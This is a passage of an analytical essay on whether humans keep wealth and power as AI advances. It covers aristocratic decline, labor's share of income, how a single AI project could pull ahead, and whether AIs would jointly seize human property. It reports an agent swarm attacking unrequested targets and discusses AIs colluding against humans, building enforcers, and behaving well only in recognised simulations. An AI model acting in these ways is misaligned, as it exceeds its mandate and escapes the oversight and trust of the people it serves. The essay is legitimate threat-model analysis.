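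Apple shows that an organization can be far more capable than any individual and still obey laws that ordinary people helped make. But it is a better example of institutions adapting to size than of their surviving a loss of human importance, because its employees, customers and regulators are all human.

### What happened to the aristocrats

In the 1870s about 7,500 families owned four fifths of the land in the British Isles, according to a review in the New York Review of Books. Land then lost much of its economic importance. In the usual story, which the historian Lawrence Stone retells in the London Review of Books' *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy*, the landed families steadily lost their wealth, power and status from about 1880.

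However, Bond and Morton (2024), in *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, studied the wealth hereditary peers left at death and found that it began to decline only after the First World War. The decline was not linked to the price of farmland. In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, farmland lost almost two thirds of its value while peers' average wealth rose in real terms. Many had evidently moved into other assets or already owned them. In every decade the typical peer left the equivalent of more than £1 million in 2018 money.

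Peers did lose ground to everyone else, but so did other rich people. The richest 1% of Britons owned about 70% of the country's wealth around 1900 and less than 20% in the early 1980s. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), an earlier article on the same records, dates the serious decline from the Second World War, because the wealth of newly ennobled businessmen had masked the losses of the interwar years. It found that peers' estates later returned to their Victorian values after adjusting for inflation, but not relative to the country's wealth.

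Taxes explain a good part of the fall. Parliament doubled the top rate of inheritance tax to 40% in 1920, and by 1950 it had reached 80%. Peers who came into their titles after the 1920 increase left almost £10 million less on average, in 2018 money, than expected from the earlier trend. Peers also lost political influence by legal means, as new parties grew and Parliament restricted the powers of the House of Lords.

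This history partly supports both sides. Hanson could point out that the group stayed rich under ordinary law for well over a century after its main asset had lost its importance. Kulveit could point out that the group lost control of the state, which then taxed away much of its fortune. One explanation for the heavy taxes is that governments were compensating the rest of society for its sacrifices in the First World War. If so, the state favored people it had needed as soldiers over people who merely owned property, and in a future war the soldiers might be AIs.

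Aristocrats also had advantages that humans overtaken by AI might lack. They were as capable as the people overtaking them, so they could sit on company boards, marry into industrial families or take jobs. British peers also fared better than many other aristocrats. *Aristocratic Wealth and Inequality in a Changing Society* (Bengtsson, Missiaia and colleagues, 2019) found more modest wealth among Sweden's nobles between 1750 and 1900, and revolutions elsewhere destroyed whole landowning classes. The British records may also make the peers look more secure than they were. Nearly a quarter of those who died left no estate that Bond and Morton could find, and some of these may have been poor, though others may have hidden their money in trusts.

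### Who would own a fully automated economy

Trammell and Patel think the economist Thomas Piketty was wrong about the past when he claimed that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Machines needed workers to operate them, so as the rich accumulated capital, each new machine earned less and the workers earned more. Once robots can operate the machines, extra capital remains useful without extra workers. Capital's share of income then approaches 100%, and those who start out rich and save the most end up owning nearly everything.

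The main proposed remedy is a global, steeply progressive tax on capital. It would have to be global because investors could otherwise avoid it by investing elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and the investor then puts all new money into the other. If returns are 5% a year, the second country will hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after around a decade. If returns are 100%, this will take less than a year. Factories that didn't need local workers could be built almost anywhere.

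Any such tax also requires a government that still answers to its people. Trammell and Patel suggest that political power can come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them, and that AI may spread the ability to destroy more widely. They compare this to exercise, which people used to get from physical work and could get at a gym once that work disappeared. But it is hard to imagine a safe political system based on citizens' ability to cause disasters, and a state might use AI surveillance to remove that ability. In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz endorses Kulveit's reply that humans' share of useful violence would fall to zero along with their share of capital, and that they would then lose control of the state.

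Mowshowitz also notes that the essay assumes humans will remain the main owners of capital and make sensible decisions about it, and that private property will stay secure on any scale, up to whole galaxies. Extreme inequality among humans follows easily from these assumptions. But Kulveit doubts them, so the essay's conclusions about inequality cannot settle whether humans would keep their wealth.

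Brian Albrecht doubts that labor's share of income will fall to zero. In Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he argues that this would happen only if machines were perfect substitutes for people in everything, or if capital kept growing faster than labor forever. People save only if they expect a return of perhaps 3 to 5% after depreciation, and AI equipment depreciates fast because better versions keep replacing it. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate of 30% a year for AI chips, so a chip would have to earn roughly 35% a year to be worth buying. If returns fell below that as chips became plentiful, investment would level off, perhaps with capital receiving 60 or 70% of income. Albrecht adds that while labor still matters, taxing capital hurts workers by leaving them less equipment to work with.

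In other models, labor's share of income falls to zero more readily. Restrepo (2025) finds that if computers can do all economically valuable work, wages approach the cost of the computing needed to replace a worker. That cost need not be zero, but labor's share still goes to zero because computing keeps expanding. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), labor income near full automation depends on how quickly the range of tasks requiring people shrinks and how much more productive AI makes people in the remaining tasks. Economists can get either result by changing these assumptions.

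The difference between zero and 30% matters less for Kulveit's argument than for Albrecht's. A state that drew a third of its income from workers would still have some reason to care about them, but less than states have now.

### Labor's share of income so far

Kulveit and colleagues say labor's share of US income has been stable at around 60% for over a century, but other figures show a decline. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) cites official data in which labor's share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. Trammell and Patel note that capital's share recently reached 44% in American business outside farming, above its historical range of 20 to 40% in rich countries.

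These figures fit the view that workers are becoming less important, but much of the decline came before today's AI systems. Globalization, weaker unions and the growth of a few dominant companies may explain part of it.

Average wages can also rise while labor's share of the economy falls. *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that more automation would have both effects in the US, though it would increase inequality and lower wages in some industries. Suppose labor's share started at 60%, and wages doubled while the economy quadrupled. Labor's share would drop to 30%, and most workers would feel better off even though employers and the tax authorities depended on them half as much. Rising wages are therefore weak evidence against gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to measure AI's share of the economy separately from labor's and capital's, and to track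 how much money AI systems spend without supervision.

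## Will one AI project pull far ahead of the others?

Shared law, property rights for AIs and a slow loss of human influence matter most if no single AI project gets far enough ahead to ignore everyone else. In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that if one project did get that far ahead, its AI's goals would decide the outcome. They disagreed about how likely such a lead was, and a good deal of evidence on that question has appeared since.

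### Engelbart's head start

Hanson began the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool. It works on a set of tools that help improve each other, keeps the main improvements to itself, and comes into the open only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking. Six years later, Engelbart's team showed about a thousand computer professionals a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had foreseen what computers could do better than almost anyone else, and it was already using its tools to build better ones. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are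 rarely enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak to be a fair test. He cared about "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. A better text editor helps a programmer a little but doesn't change the programmer's brain.

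Hanson and Yudkowsky also chose different precedents. Hanson wrote that our form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of any other on Earth, while farming and industry left much smaller gaps between the winners and the rest. He attributed the smaller gaps mainly to leaks of information. People could copy a neighbor's plow or steam engine after seeing it, but chimpanzees could not copy the human brain. Yudkowsky set farming and industry aside and looked to the first self-copying molecules and the human brain, which took over the world. With so few cases, the conclusion one draws from this history depends mostly on whether one assumes AI is more like a plow or a brain.

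Besides crucial design choices and ease of copying, Hanson's 15 "friendliness factors" include very unequal starting resources and wins that make the next win easier, both of which widen the gaps between competitors. They also include shared standards and competitors' need for supplies from each other, which narrow the gaps. Yudkowsky accepted all the factors and added some of his own, including recursivity, so he and Hanson disagreed mainly about which factors would matter most.

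### Whether AIs can trade what they learn

The answer depended largely on whether AIs could share knowledge. If they could, the whole population of AIs might improve together, with no one system far in front. Yudkowsky thought this very unlikely. He wrote that two AIs that each see an apple for the first time will each form a concept of it, but if their designs differ, their thoughts will in effect be in different languages. He also pointed out that AI researchers of the time hardly ever bought ready-made knowledge for a new system, because it was easier to let the system learn everything again.

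In *Shared AI Wins*, a post from December 6, 2008, reprinted in his ebook with Yudkowsky, Hanson answered that new technologies nearly always start out in a wide variety of styles. Some cars once ran on steam, for example, and cities sent mail through pneumatic tubes. As people find out what works, popular approaches become standards, competitors concentrate on small variations, and those who stick with odd designs fall behind. Hanson wrote that AI researchers did not share because they were more interested in writing papers than in making real systems, while commercial software developers tried much harder to be compatible.

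Hanson hoped that Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, might start a community that shared its content. He called it "pure fantasy" to think that feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture could produce human-level intelligence.

Large language models have since shown that Hanson was right about standards. The leading developers have converged on similar designs, and a technique that works at one company tends to turn up at the others. But he was wrong to call it a fantasy to build AI by feeding enormous amounts of data into a fairly simple architecture. Developers now do this, and Cyc's hand-entered facts played no real part in it. The data is mostly text that people wrote, though, which supports Hanson's claim to Yudkowsky that an AI would have to inherit "big chunks of the vast human content heritage", even if nobody had to organize it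 for the models first.

Yudkowsky was right that what one AI learns can't simply be copied into another. The numbers inside one model are useless inside a model of a different design, so companies still train their models separately. But AIs turned out not to need a common internal language, because they can exchange ordinary text. A developer can have a strong model answer millions of questions and train a weaker one on the answers, which is called distillation. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because the Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill from and worse algorithms to steal.

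Some companies go further and publish a model's weights, which immediately gives others everything the model learned, but they share less about how they made it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data.

Yudkowsky also expected that AI would need insight into intelligence, as chemistry had needed insight into matter. A breakthrough of that kind might have put one team far ahead of the rest. In a post published the day after *Shared AI Wins*, he made fun of people who wanted to use neural networks because the networks solved problems without anyone knowing how. What happened was closer to the approach he mocked. Progress came from more computing power, more data and many smaller improvements that several companies could find or copy. On the whole, Hanson has been closer to right on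 this point so far, at least for the period in which humans have done most of the research.

### How much a three-month lead is worth

Whether a lead is dangerous depends on how fast everyone is moving. Suppose capability doubles every d months, and a follower on the same path is L months behind. The leader's capability is then 2^(L/d) times the follower's. For a lead of three months this gives:

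| Time for capability to double | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times |
| 1 month | 8 times |
| Half a month | 64 times |
| 1 week | About 8,000 times |

So the same three-month lead could be a minor commercial advantage or something like the gap between a modern army and one with spears. The gap in capability could become that large even if the lead in time stayed the same.

Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks the best closed models could do doubled every 5.5 months, and that open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind. The closed models could therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74). Mozilla also found that the open models were improving faster, with a doubling time of 3.9 months. If both trends continued, the open models would catch up in about 11 months, but trends in AI often don't continue.

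The formula is a problem for Hanson, who thought a local takeoff very unlikely. He expected the economy to double somewhere between weekly and monthly once ems arrived. A three-month lead would be worth a factor of eight if the economy doubled monthly and about 8,000 if it doubled weekly, which looks a lot like a local takeoff.

His best answer is probably that the three-month lead would shrink, because followers could also use fast AIs to work out what the leader had done. If everything sped up tenfold, including copying, a three-month lead would become nine days and the ratio between leader and follower would not change. But some of the ways followers catch up depend on human speed. Followers may have to wait for the leader to release a product, for an employee to change jobs, or for a builder to finish a data center, though the leader needs data centers too. The outcome depends on whether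 leaks speed up as much as research does, and I know of no good measurement of that.

A project with a large lead in capability would not necessarily have an equally large lead in power. A company whose AI was eight times as capable as its rivals' by some measure would still have one set of offices, in a country whose army could seize them. It is unclear how large a lead the company would need to overpower everyone else. That would depend on how well others defended their computers and how much the AI could do without factories.

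### How close the developers are

In late 2026 the three leading companies were very close. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, then open only to selected users, came first on October 28 on the intelligence index run by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. Anthropic took the lead less than two weeks later with Claude Fable 5.2, and such a quick change does not look like a foom, in which one project's AI rapidly pulls far ahead of the rest. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon third. As a coding agent, Neon scored about as well as Fable 5.2 at roughly half the cost per task.

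Open-weight models are the next group back. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag has varied rather than steadily shrinking. At release, Llama 3.1 405B (2024) was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64.

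Measured lags also depend on the test. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, 2026) found a longer gap in cybersecurity, a skill that may matter more than most if one project ever tries to overpower the others. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against using one set of benchmarks for models of every period. It says that hardly anyone did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, despite the excitement over it in January 2025, while the open models of summer 2026 could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic rich.

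A more serious problem is that all these comparisons use released models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and there is now direct evidence of stronger private models. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic published charts of its models' progress. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, the charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had disclosed an unreleased November model. Followers are therefore further behind the strongest models than the public lags suggest. The disclosures don't show either company far ahead of the other.

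### Ideas, chips and secrets

How long a lead lasts depends partly on what it consists of. On the day Anthropic published those charts, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that much of the recent growth in capability had come from better algorithms, not just more computing power. According to the Chinese news site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish added that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that outsiders had usually overestimated the figure.

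This could favor followers, because ideas spread more easily than chips, and a follower who learned the idea would not need a very large computer to use it. In the forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) drew the worrying conclusion that plans to control AI by monitoring large computers may already be out of date. One commenter pointed out that McCandlish's figure covers most of the year's Claude models, so the very strongest could still have used more.

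But a company can also keep an idea secret, and Anthropic is trying to. The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks there in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". As ideas become more valuable, companies will have more reason to prevent the leaks Hanson describes.

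### AI that does AI research

Yudkowsky's recursivity, in which AI helps improve AI, has started to matter. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude was leading a quarter of the work on its next models, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether AI can choose good experiments, which many people had expected to remain a human strength. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments for eight open-ended research problems, and a fixed coding agent ran them. Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each problem by any of 24 recruited experts. AI's efficiency by this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, a project whose AI was three months ahead in choosing experiments would use computing power twice as efficiently as its rival.

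METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speedup.

When METR included every developer's models, the speedup was only 1.4 times. If that difference is real and lasts, Anthropic is pulling ahead of the rest of the field by at least half a year of progress at the old pace every year. Someone worried about a foom should look for this kind of gap. METR gives two less dramatic explanations, which are that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The close rankings in November also count against a widening gap, though only among released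 models.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of the speedup is due to AI. Researchers need computers to test their ideas, so a company has a strong reason to buy more computers when its researchers become more productive. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Ten times as much research labor then makes progress 3.5 times as fast if compute stays the same, and ten times as fast if compute also grows tenfold. After allowing for Anthropic's extra research computers, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

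If this is right, it is less plausible that a small project's AI could rapidly improve itself and pull far ahead, because the project would run out of computing power. Rich companies would be no less dominant, since a large enough advantage in research computing could survive even if all their ideas leaked.

### The parameter r

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask what would happen if AI did all the research on AI software while the stock of computers stayed fixed. In their model, the answer depends mainly on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles.

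Better software lets the same computers run more or better AI researchers, so each doubling of software also doubles the rate of research. But each doubling takes more effort than the last because researchers make the easy discoveries first. If the required effort grows by a factor of 2^(1/r) each time while the rate of research grows by a factor of 2, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If r is 1, doublings arrive at a steady pace. If r is above 1, they come faster and faster, and if it is below 1, they slow down even though AI does all the research.

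Yudkowsky sketched a cruder model in 2008. He reasoned that if the people who improve computers ran on those computers, progress would follow dy/dt = e^y. The solution, y = −ln(C − t), reaches infinity at time C. He didn't expect progress to become literally infinite, but the model left out the growing difficulty of research, which r is meant to capture.

In a follow-up paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden used values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Values across that range lead to very different futures. Suppose software efficiency at first doubles every six months, and a follower is three months behind on the same path.

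| r | Time for ten doublings | Leader's advantage at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 60 months | 1.4 times |
| 1.2 | 38 months | 2.6 times |
| 3.6 | 15 months | About 110 times |

With r at 1.2 the process speeds up, but the leader is still only a few times better than the follower after software has become a thousand times as efficient. With r at 3.6 nearly all the progress comes in the last few weeks, so a follower three months behind has made little of it when the leader finishes. An r above 1 therefore lets one project leave the others behind only if r is well above 1, the lead is long, or the process continues for many more doublings.

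Researchers have not settled on a value for r. They estimate it from the history of fields such as computer vision, where both the effort and the improvement are hard to measure, and nobody knows whether future AI research will resemble those fields. Computing power is the other main uncertainty. If an estimate of r assumes that the number of research computers grows along with the number of researchers, but the number of computers actually stays fixed, then under Greenblatt's formula r must exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8, before progress speeds up. One could reply that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs.

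The best recent evidence slightly favors the higher values of r. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic that would stop progress from accelerating further ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement). But Anthropic was adding computers at the time, and r describes what happens when a company can't, so Anthropic's recent record alone is weak evidence about r.

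### Proposals to slow the leader

If leads become more dangerous as progress speeds up, one remedy is to slow it down. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a law to do that in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposes a general pause but wants a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before anyone could use a new and significantly more capable model to improve its successors. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

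Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, expects the 60-to-90-day wait to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The two estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because both come from the AI Futures Project's model of takeoff. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic's offer to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near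 the Grand Canyon.

The wait could have a larger effect on the gaps between developers than on the time available for safety research, which is what these critics ask about. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days after a closed model had reached its level. If Anthropic alone waited 60 days before using each new model to develop the next one, rivals could close much of the gap. A rival not bound by the rule could even start distilling from the new model as soon as it went on sale, while its maker was still waiting. If every developer waited, their ranking would stay much the same, but the doubling time would be longer, so a lead of the same length would give a smaller advantage.

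That makes a waiting period attractive to anyone who, like Hanson, would rather see many comparable projects than one winner. It is also why Amodei worries about who else is in the race. He writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and a rule that applied only in the United States would use up some of the American lead. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would require slowing down for many years, far longer than that lead, so he wants an agreement with China.

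OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that each company agree not to push pretraining loss below certain levels until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomes the idea but points out that this measure doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore respect the limit and still pull ahead.

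### Many copies, few goals

Even if no project ever gets far ahead, there may still be far fewer kinds of AI than the number of AIs suggests. If three companies each ran ten million copies of a single model, 30 million agents would be at work, but only three training processes would have shaped what they were inclined to do. A flaw in one of those processes could appear in ten million agents at once.

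Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, reports that after a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, Amodei, who runs an AI company himself, feared what a more capable swarm with the same misalignment might do.

Copies of the same model do not all behave alike. One may negotiate for a buyer while another negotiates for the seller, and each has its own instructions, tools and memory. In that sense, a single model can supply an economy with millions of opposed parties. If copies follow their instructions even when these conflict with their trained inclinations, the number of owners is what matters, and Hanson's picture of an economy with many independent parties is roughly right. If they follow their inclinations instead, ten million agents may act more like a single very large agent.

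Leaks of information make this worse. Hanson liked them because they keep competitors close together, but they do so by making the competitors' AIs more alike. A developer that trains on the outputs of a rival's model may pick up that model's quirks along with its skills, much as Microsoft's Sydney character appeared in other companies' models. Models trained on the same internet data, with similar methods and partly on each other's outputs, might share blind spots or goals that no one intended. A close race between companies is therefore fairly good evidence against a foom, but only weak evidence that their AIs will have different goals.

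## Would AIs that respect each other's property also respect ours?

Suppose that no AI project gets far ahead of the others, and that AIs with different owners and goals come to hold most of the world's wealth. They would need rules to protect their property. Yudkowsky expects the AIs to agree on rules that leave humans out, while Assadi expects each AI to hold back from robbing humans for fear that the others would rob it next. Who is right depends largely on whether the AIs could convincingly promise not to rob each other after robbing humans.

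### How much fear would protect a human share

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows what such a promise would be worth. Humans own a share h of all wealth and cannot resist. The AIs own the rest, 1 − h. If they take everything humans have and divide it in proportion to what each already owns, an AI's holdings grow by a fraction h/(1 − h). But there is a probability q that the other AIs exclude it next and it loses its original holdings, and the disruption destroys a fraction c of what every AI had before. Taking is a bad deal for the AI if

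q + c > h/(1 − h).

| Human share of all wealth | What q + c must exceed to protect it |
|---|---|
| 1% | About 1% |
| 10% | About 11% |
| 25% | About 33% |
| 50% | 100% |

As with Hanson's retirees, a smaller share is easier to protect. If humans owned 1% of everything, a 2% risk of being the next to lose their own property would be enough to deter the AIs from seizing it. The model covers only outright seizure, so humans could still lose their share lawfully, through taxes or slow growth.

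The table assumes that an AI keeps what it took from humans even if the other AIs later rob it. If it would lose that too, and the disruption destroyed the same fraction of everything, the condition would be (1 − q)(1 − c) < 1 − h. This change makes almost no difference when humans own a small share, but when they own half, it lowers the necessary risk from 100% to about 50%.

A bigger weakness is that the model includes what an AI loses if it is the next victim but not what it gains if another AI is. When the survivors divide a victim's property, the AIs as a group lose only what the disruption destroys. Apart from that loss, q would not deter an AI that cared only about its average holdings and thought itself no likelier than others to be the victim. The fear of being next deters AIs that dislike risk, as most people do, and AIs weak enough to expect to be the victim. A paperclip maximizer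 that valued its millionth paperclip as much as its first would not dislike risk. So humans might have to rely mainly on there being enough weaker AIs to stop the strong ones.

They would also have to act early. Once most AIs have started taking human property, an AI that stays out gets none of it, still suffers the disruption, and may be no safer from exclusion. The inequality shows whether AIs would want the taking to begin, but it is little help in predicting whether any one of them would refuse to join in later.

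If the AIs can guarantee that they will exclude only humans, q falls to zero and only c protects humans. c would also shrink, because much of the disruption would have come from frightened owners who stopped working and investing. It would then include only the damage from the seizure itself and the cost of separating human property from AI property. The second cost might be considerable. For example, if AIs had lent money against human houses or owned bonds issued by human-owned companies, they would argue after the seizure about who should pay the lenders.

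The guarantee would not have to be perfect. If humans owned 10% of all wealth and the disruption cost the AIs 2%, taking human property would be profitable once each AI was about 91% confident that it would not be next. If humans owned 1% and the disruption cost 0.2%, each AI would need to be more than 99% confident.

### Why AIs might fail to agree

Political scientists have studied a similar problem between states. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders would fight when a settlement would spare both sides the losses of war, and defended two main answers.

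One cause of conflict is private information. Each side knows more about its own strength and resolve than the other does, and has a reason to exaggerate them to get a better deal. Suppose two AIs, A and B, are dividing property worth $100 billion, and fighting over it would cost each $10 billion. B doesn't know whether A is strong, with an 80% chance of winning, or average, with a 50% chance. A strong A expects $70 billion from fighting and won't accept less. An average A expects $40 billion. B could offer $70 billion and be sure of peace, but it would overpay if A was average. If B thinks the chance that A is strong is below 60%, it does better on average by offering $40 billion, even though a strong A will then fight. Talking doesn't help, because an average A would also claim to be strong.

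Fearon's other answer is a commitment problem, where a deal would suit both sides now but one of them would later have a reason to break it. He uses this to explain preventive wars, in which a declining power attacks a rising one. The rising power would promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing would hold it to that promise. Fearon also considers indivisible stakes, such as a throne, but finds them a less convincing explanation because states can usually make side payments. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are a kind of commitment problem.

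AIs planning to rob humans might have to divide the proceeds without knowing each other's strength, and an equal division might not stay equal. If two groups of AIs started with equal resources, and one doubled its resources every year while the other increased its own by half, the faster group would have more than four times as much after five years. The slower group would have good reason to refuse the deal, or to attack the faster group while it still could.

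Assadi relies on these obstacles to argue that AIs would keep the existing system of property. But Fearon was explaining why wars happen, and AIs that fail to agree might fight each other, partly over human land and factories. Failed bargaining protects humans only if AIs then fall back on the existing rules. They probably would at first, since they would start out under those rules. They would be less likely to do so after a war among AIs, or after building their own courts.

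### What AIs could prove to each other

AIs might have ways of making promises that states lack. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines a credible commitment as one that others believe will be kept. An AI could, for example, commit to erasing a secret after using it, which a person cannot reliably do. If AIs promised each other to rob only humans, they could make that promise credible mainly by inspecting each other's code, comparing weights and building a joint enforcer.

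Reading code works well in theory, as Tennenholtz showed for simple programs. But a neural network's readable code mostly describes how to multiply very large tables of numbers, and what the network will do depends on those numbers. Nobody can yet reliably tell from them whether an AI will turn on others in ten years. Hammond and colleagues note that this kind of mutual transparency has no practical applications yet.

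AIs could learn more by experiment, since anyone with a copy of a network can run it through thousands of simulated betrayals and see what it does. Hammond and colleagues describe theoretical results in which such simulations reduce the losses from mistrust, but researchers have yet to study them with real strategic agents. A clever AI might recognize a simulation and behave well only there. Handing over a copy is also dangerous, because a rival could search it for weaknesses or use it. And the owner might hand over one network and run another, so the parties would need some proof of which one was running. Cryptographers are working on such proofs.

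Checking whether two AIs have identical weights is much easier than understanding the weights. Two copies of one model could compare files and conclude that they have the same inclinations, without knowing what those are. Copies could therefore find each other's promises fairly believable, though different instructions and memories might still set them against each other. Comparing weights would help much less with AIs from rival developers, and a deal that excluded only humans would have to include those AIs too.

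A jointly built enforcer, which Assadi calls a treaty bot, could punish any AI that broke the agreement. He warns that it might contain a hidden back door, and that less sophisticated parties might be unable to help design or inspect it. Humans could be among those parties, and the strongest AIs might then build an enforcer that protected only themselves. Weaker AIs would also be unprotected, so they would have a reason to defend the old property rules.

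An enforcer must also be hard to switch off, or the AIs under it could escape it. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the country's leaders could not give the order. Hammond and colleagues use it to show that the feature that makes a commitment credible also makes a mistake hard to stop. AIs might hesitate to put all their property under a machine that could misjudge them and that nobody could overrule.

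AIs could use these methods to make threats as well as promises. An AI that could bind itself to attack anyone who sheltered humans might frighten the others into helping seize human property. But AIs could equally bind themselves to defend every existing owner, including humans. That agreement would be simpler in one respect, because nobody would have to decide who counted as an AI or which companies were partly human.

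The opacity of today's networks is a weak basis for long-term safety, though. AIs far more capable than humans might learn to read networks or design new ones that are easier to read, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. Even then, an inspection would cover only the AI as it was that day. An AI that keeps learning or builds a successor would have to make commitments on behalf of minds that don't exist yet, so Fearon's commitment problem would return.

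### What past seizures suggest

Assadi also argues from history. His cases illustrate his argument better than they test it, because he chose them to support his proposal and historians may dispute what he writes about motives and costs. The table presents the cases as he describes them.

| Case | Did the parties share a legal order? | Did the taking stay within one group? | What did it cost the takers? |
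|---|---|---|---|
| Cherokee removal | Partly, through treaties | Yes, Native American tribes | Harder negotiations with other tribes and worse wars |
| Tasmania | No | Yes, the native Tasmanians | A brief colonial war |
| British India | Not before the conquest | Yes, but much property survived | Assadi gives no estimate |
| Soviet War Communism | Yes, before the revolution | No, it spread across the economy | Economic collapse and a retreat from the policy |

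The Cherokees and several other tribes had treaties with the US government. Assadi writes that Thomas Jefferson's policy was to encourage tribes to take up more efficient farming, so that they would need less land and the United States could take most of it without harming them. Andrew Jackson's administration instead stripped the tribes of their lands and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi blames racist ideology and the government's inability to keep white settlers off Cherokee land. He thinks the decision was a damaging mistake because it gave other tribes less reason to trust American offers.

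This supports the claim that breaking promises harms those who break them, but not the claim that takers fear being next. The harm Assadi describes came from other tribes. He doesn't mention white landowners who began to worry about their own deeds, and q would correspond to their security. The settlers on Cherokee land illustrate another problem. Even if most AIs wanted to respect human property, they would have to use some resources to police the AIs that didn't.

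Assadi regards Tasmania as the most plausible case in which taking everything was clearly in the takers' interest. Rising seas had cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years before the colonists arrived, and he argues that its people had lost most of their technology, though some claims about this are disputed. The colonists found no authorities to negotiate with. They killed many Tasmanians in a short war and sent the survivors to a penal colony. This is close to what Yudkowsky fears, because the colonists were vastly more powerful and could take everything while keeping their own property law intact.

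In India, by contrast, the British did not confiscate everything, and some royal houses that predated colonial rule kept their lands until 1948. So conquerors may leave a good deal of property alone. But Indians could farm, trade, pay taxes and serve in the army, which gave the British reasons to let them keep property, and AIs might not have such reasons with humans. British rule ended in 1947, so the royal houses Assadi mentions kept their lands for only about a year after it, which suggests that property protected by one regime may not be safe under the next.

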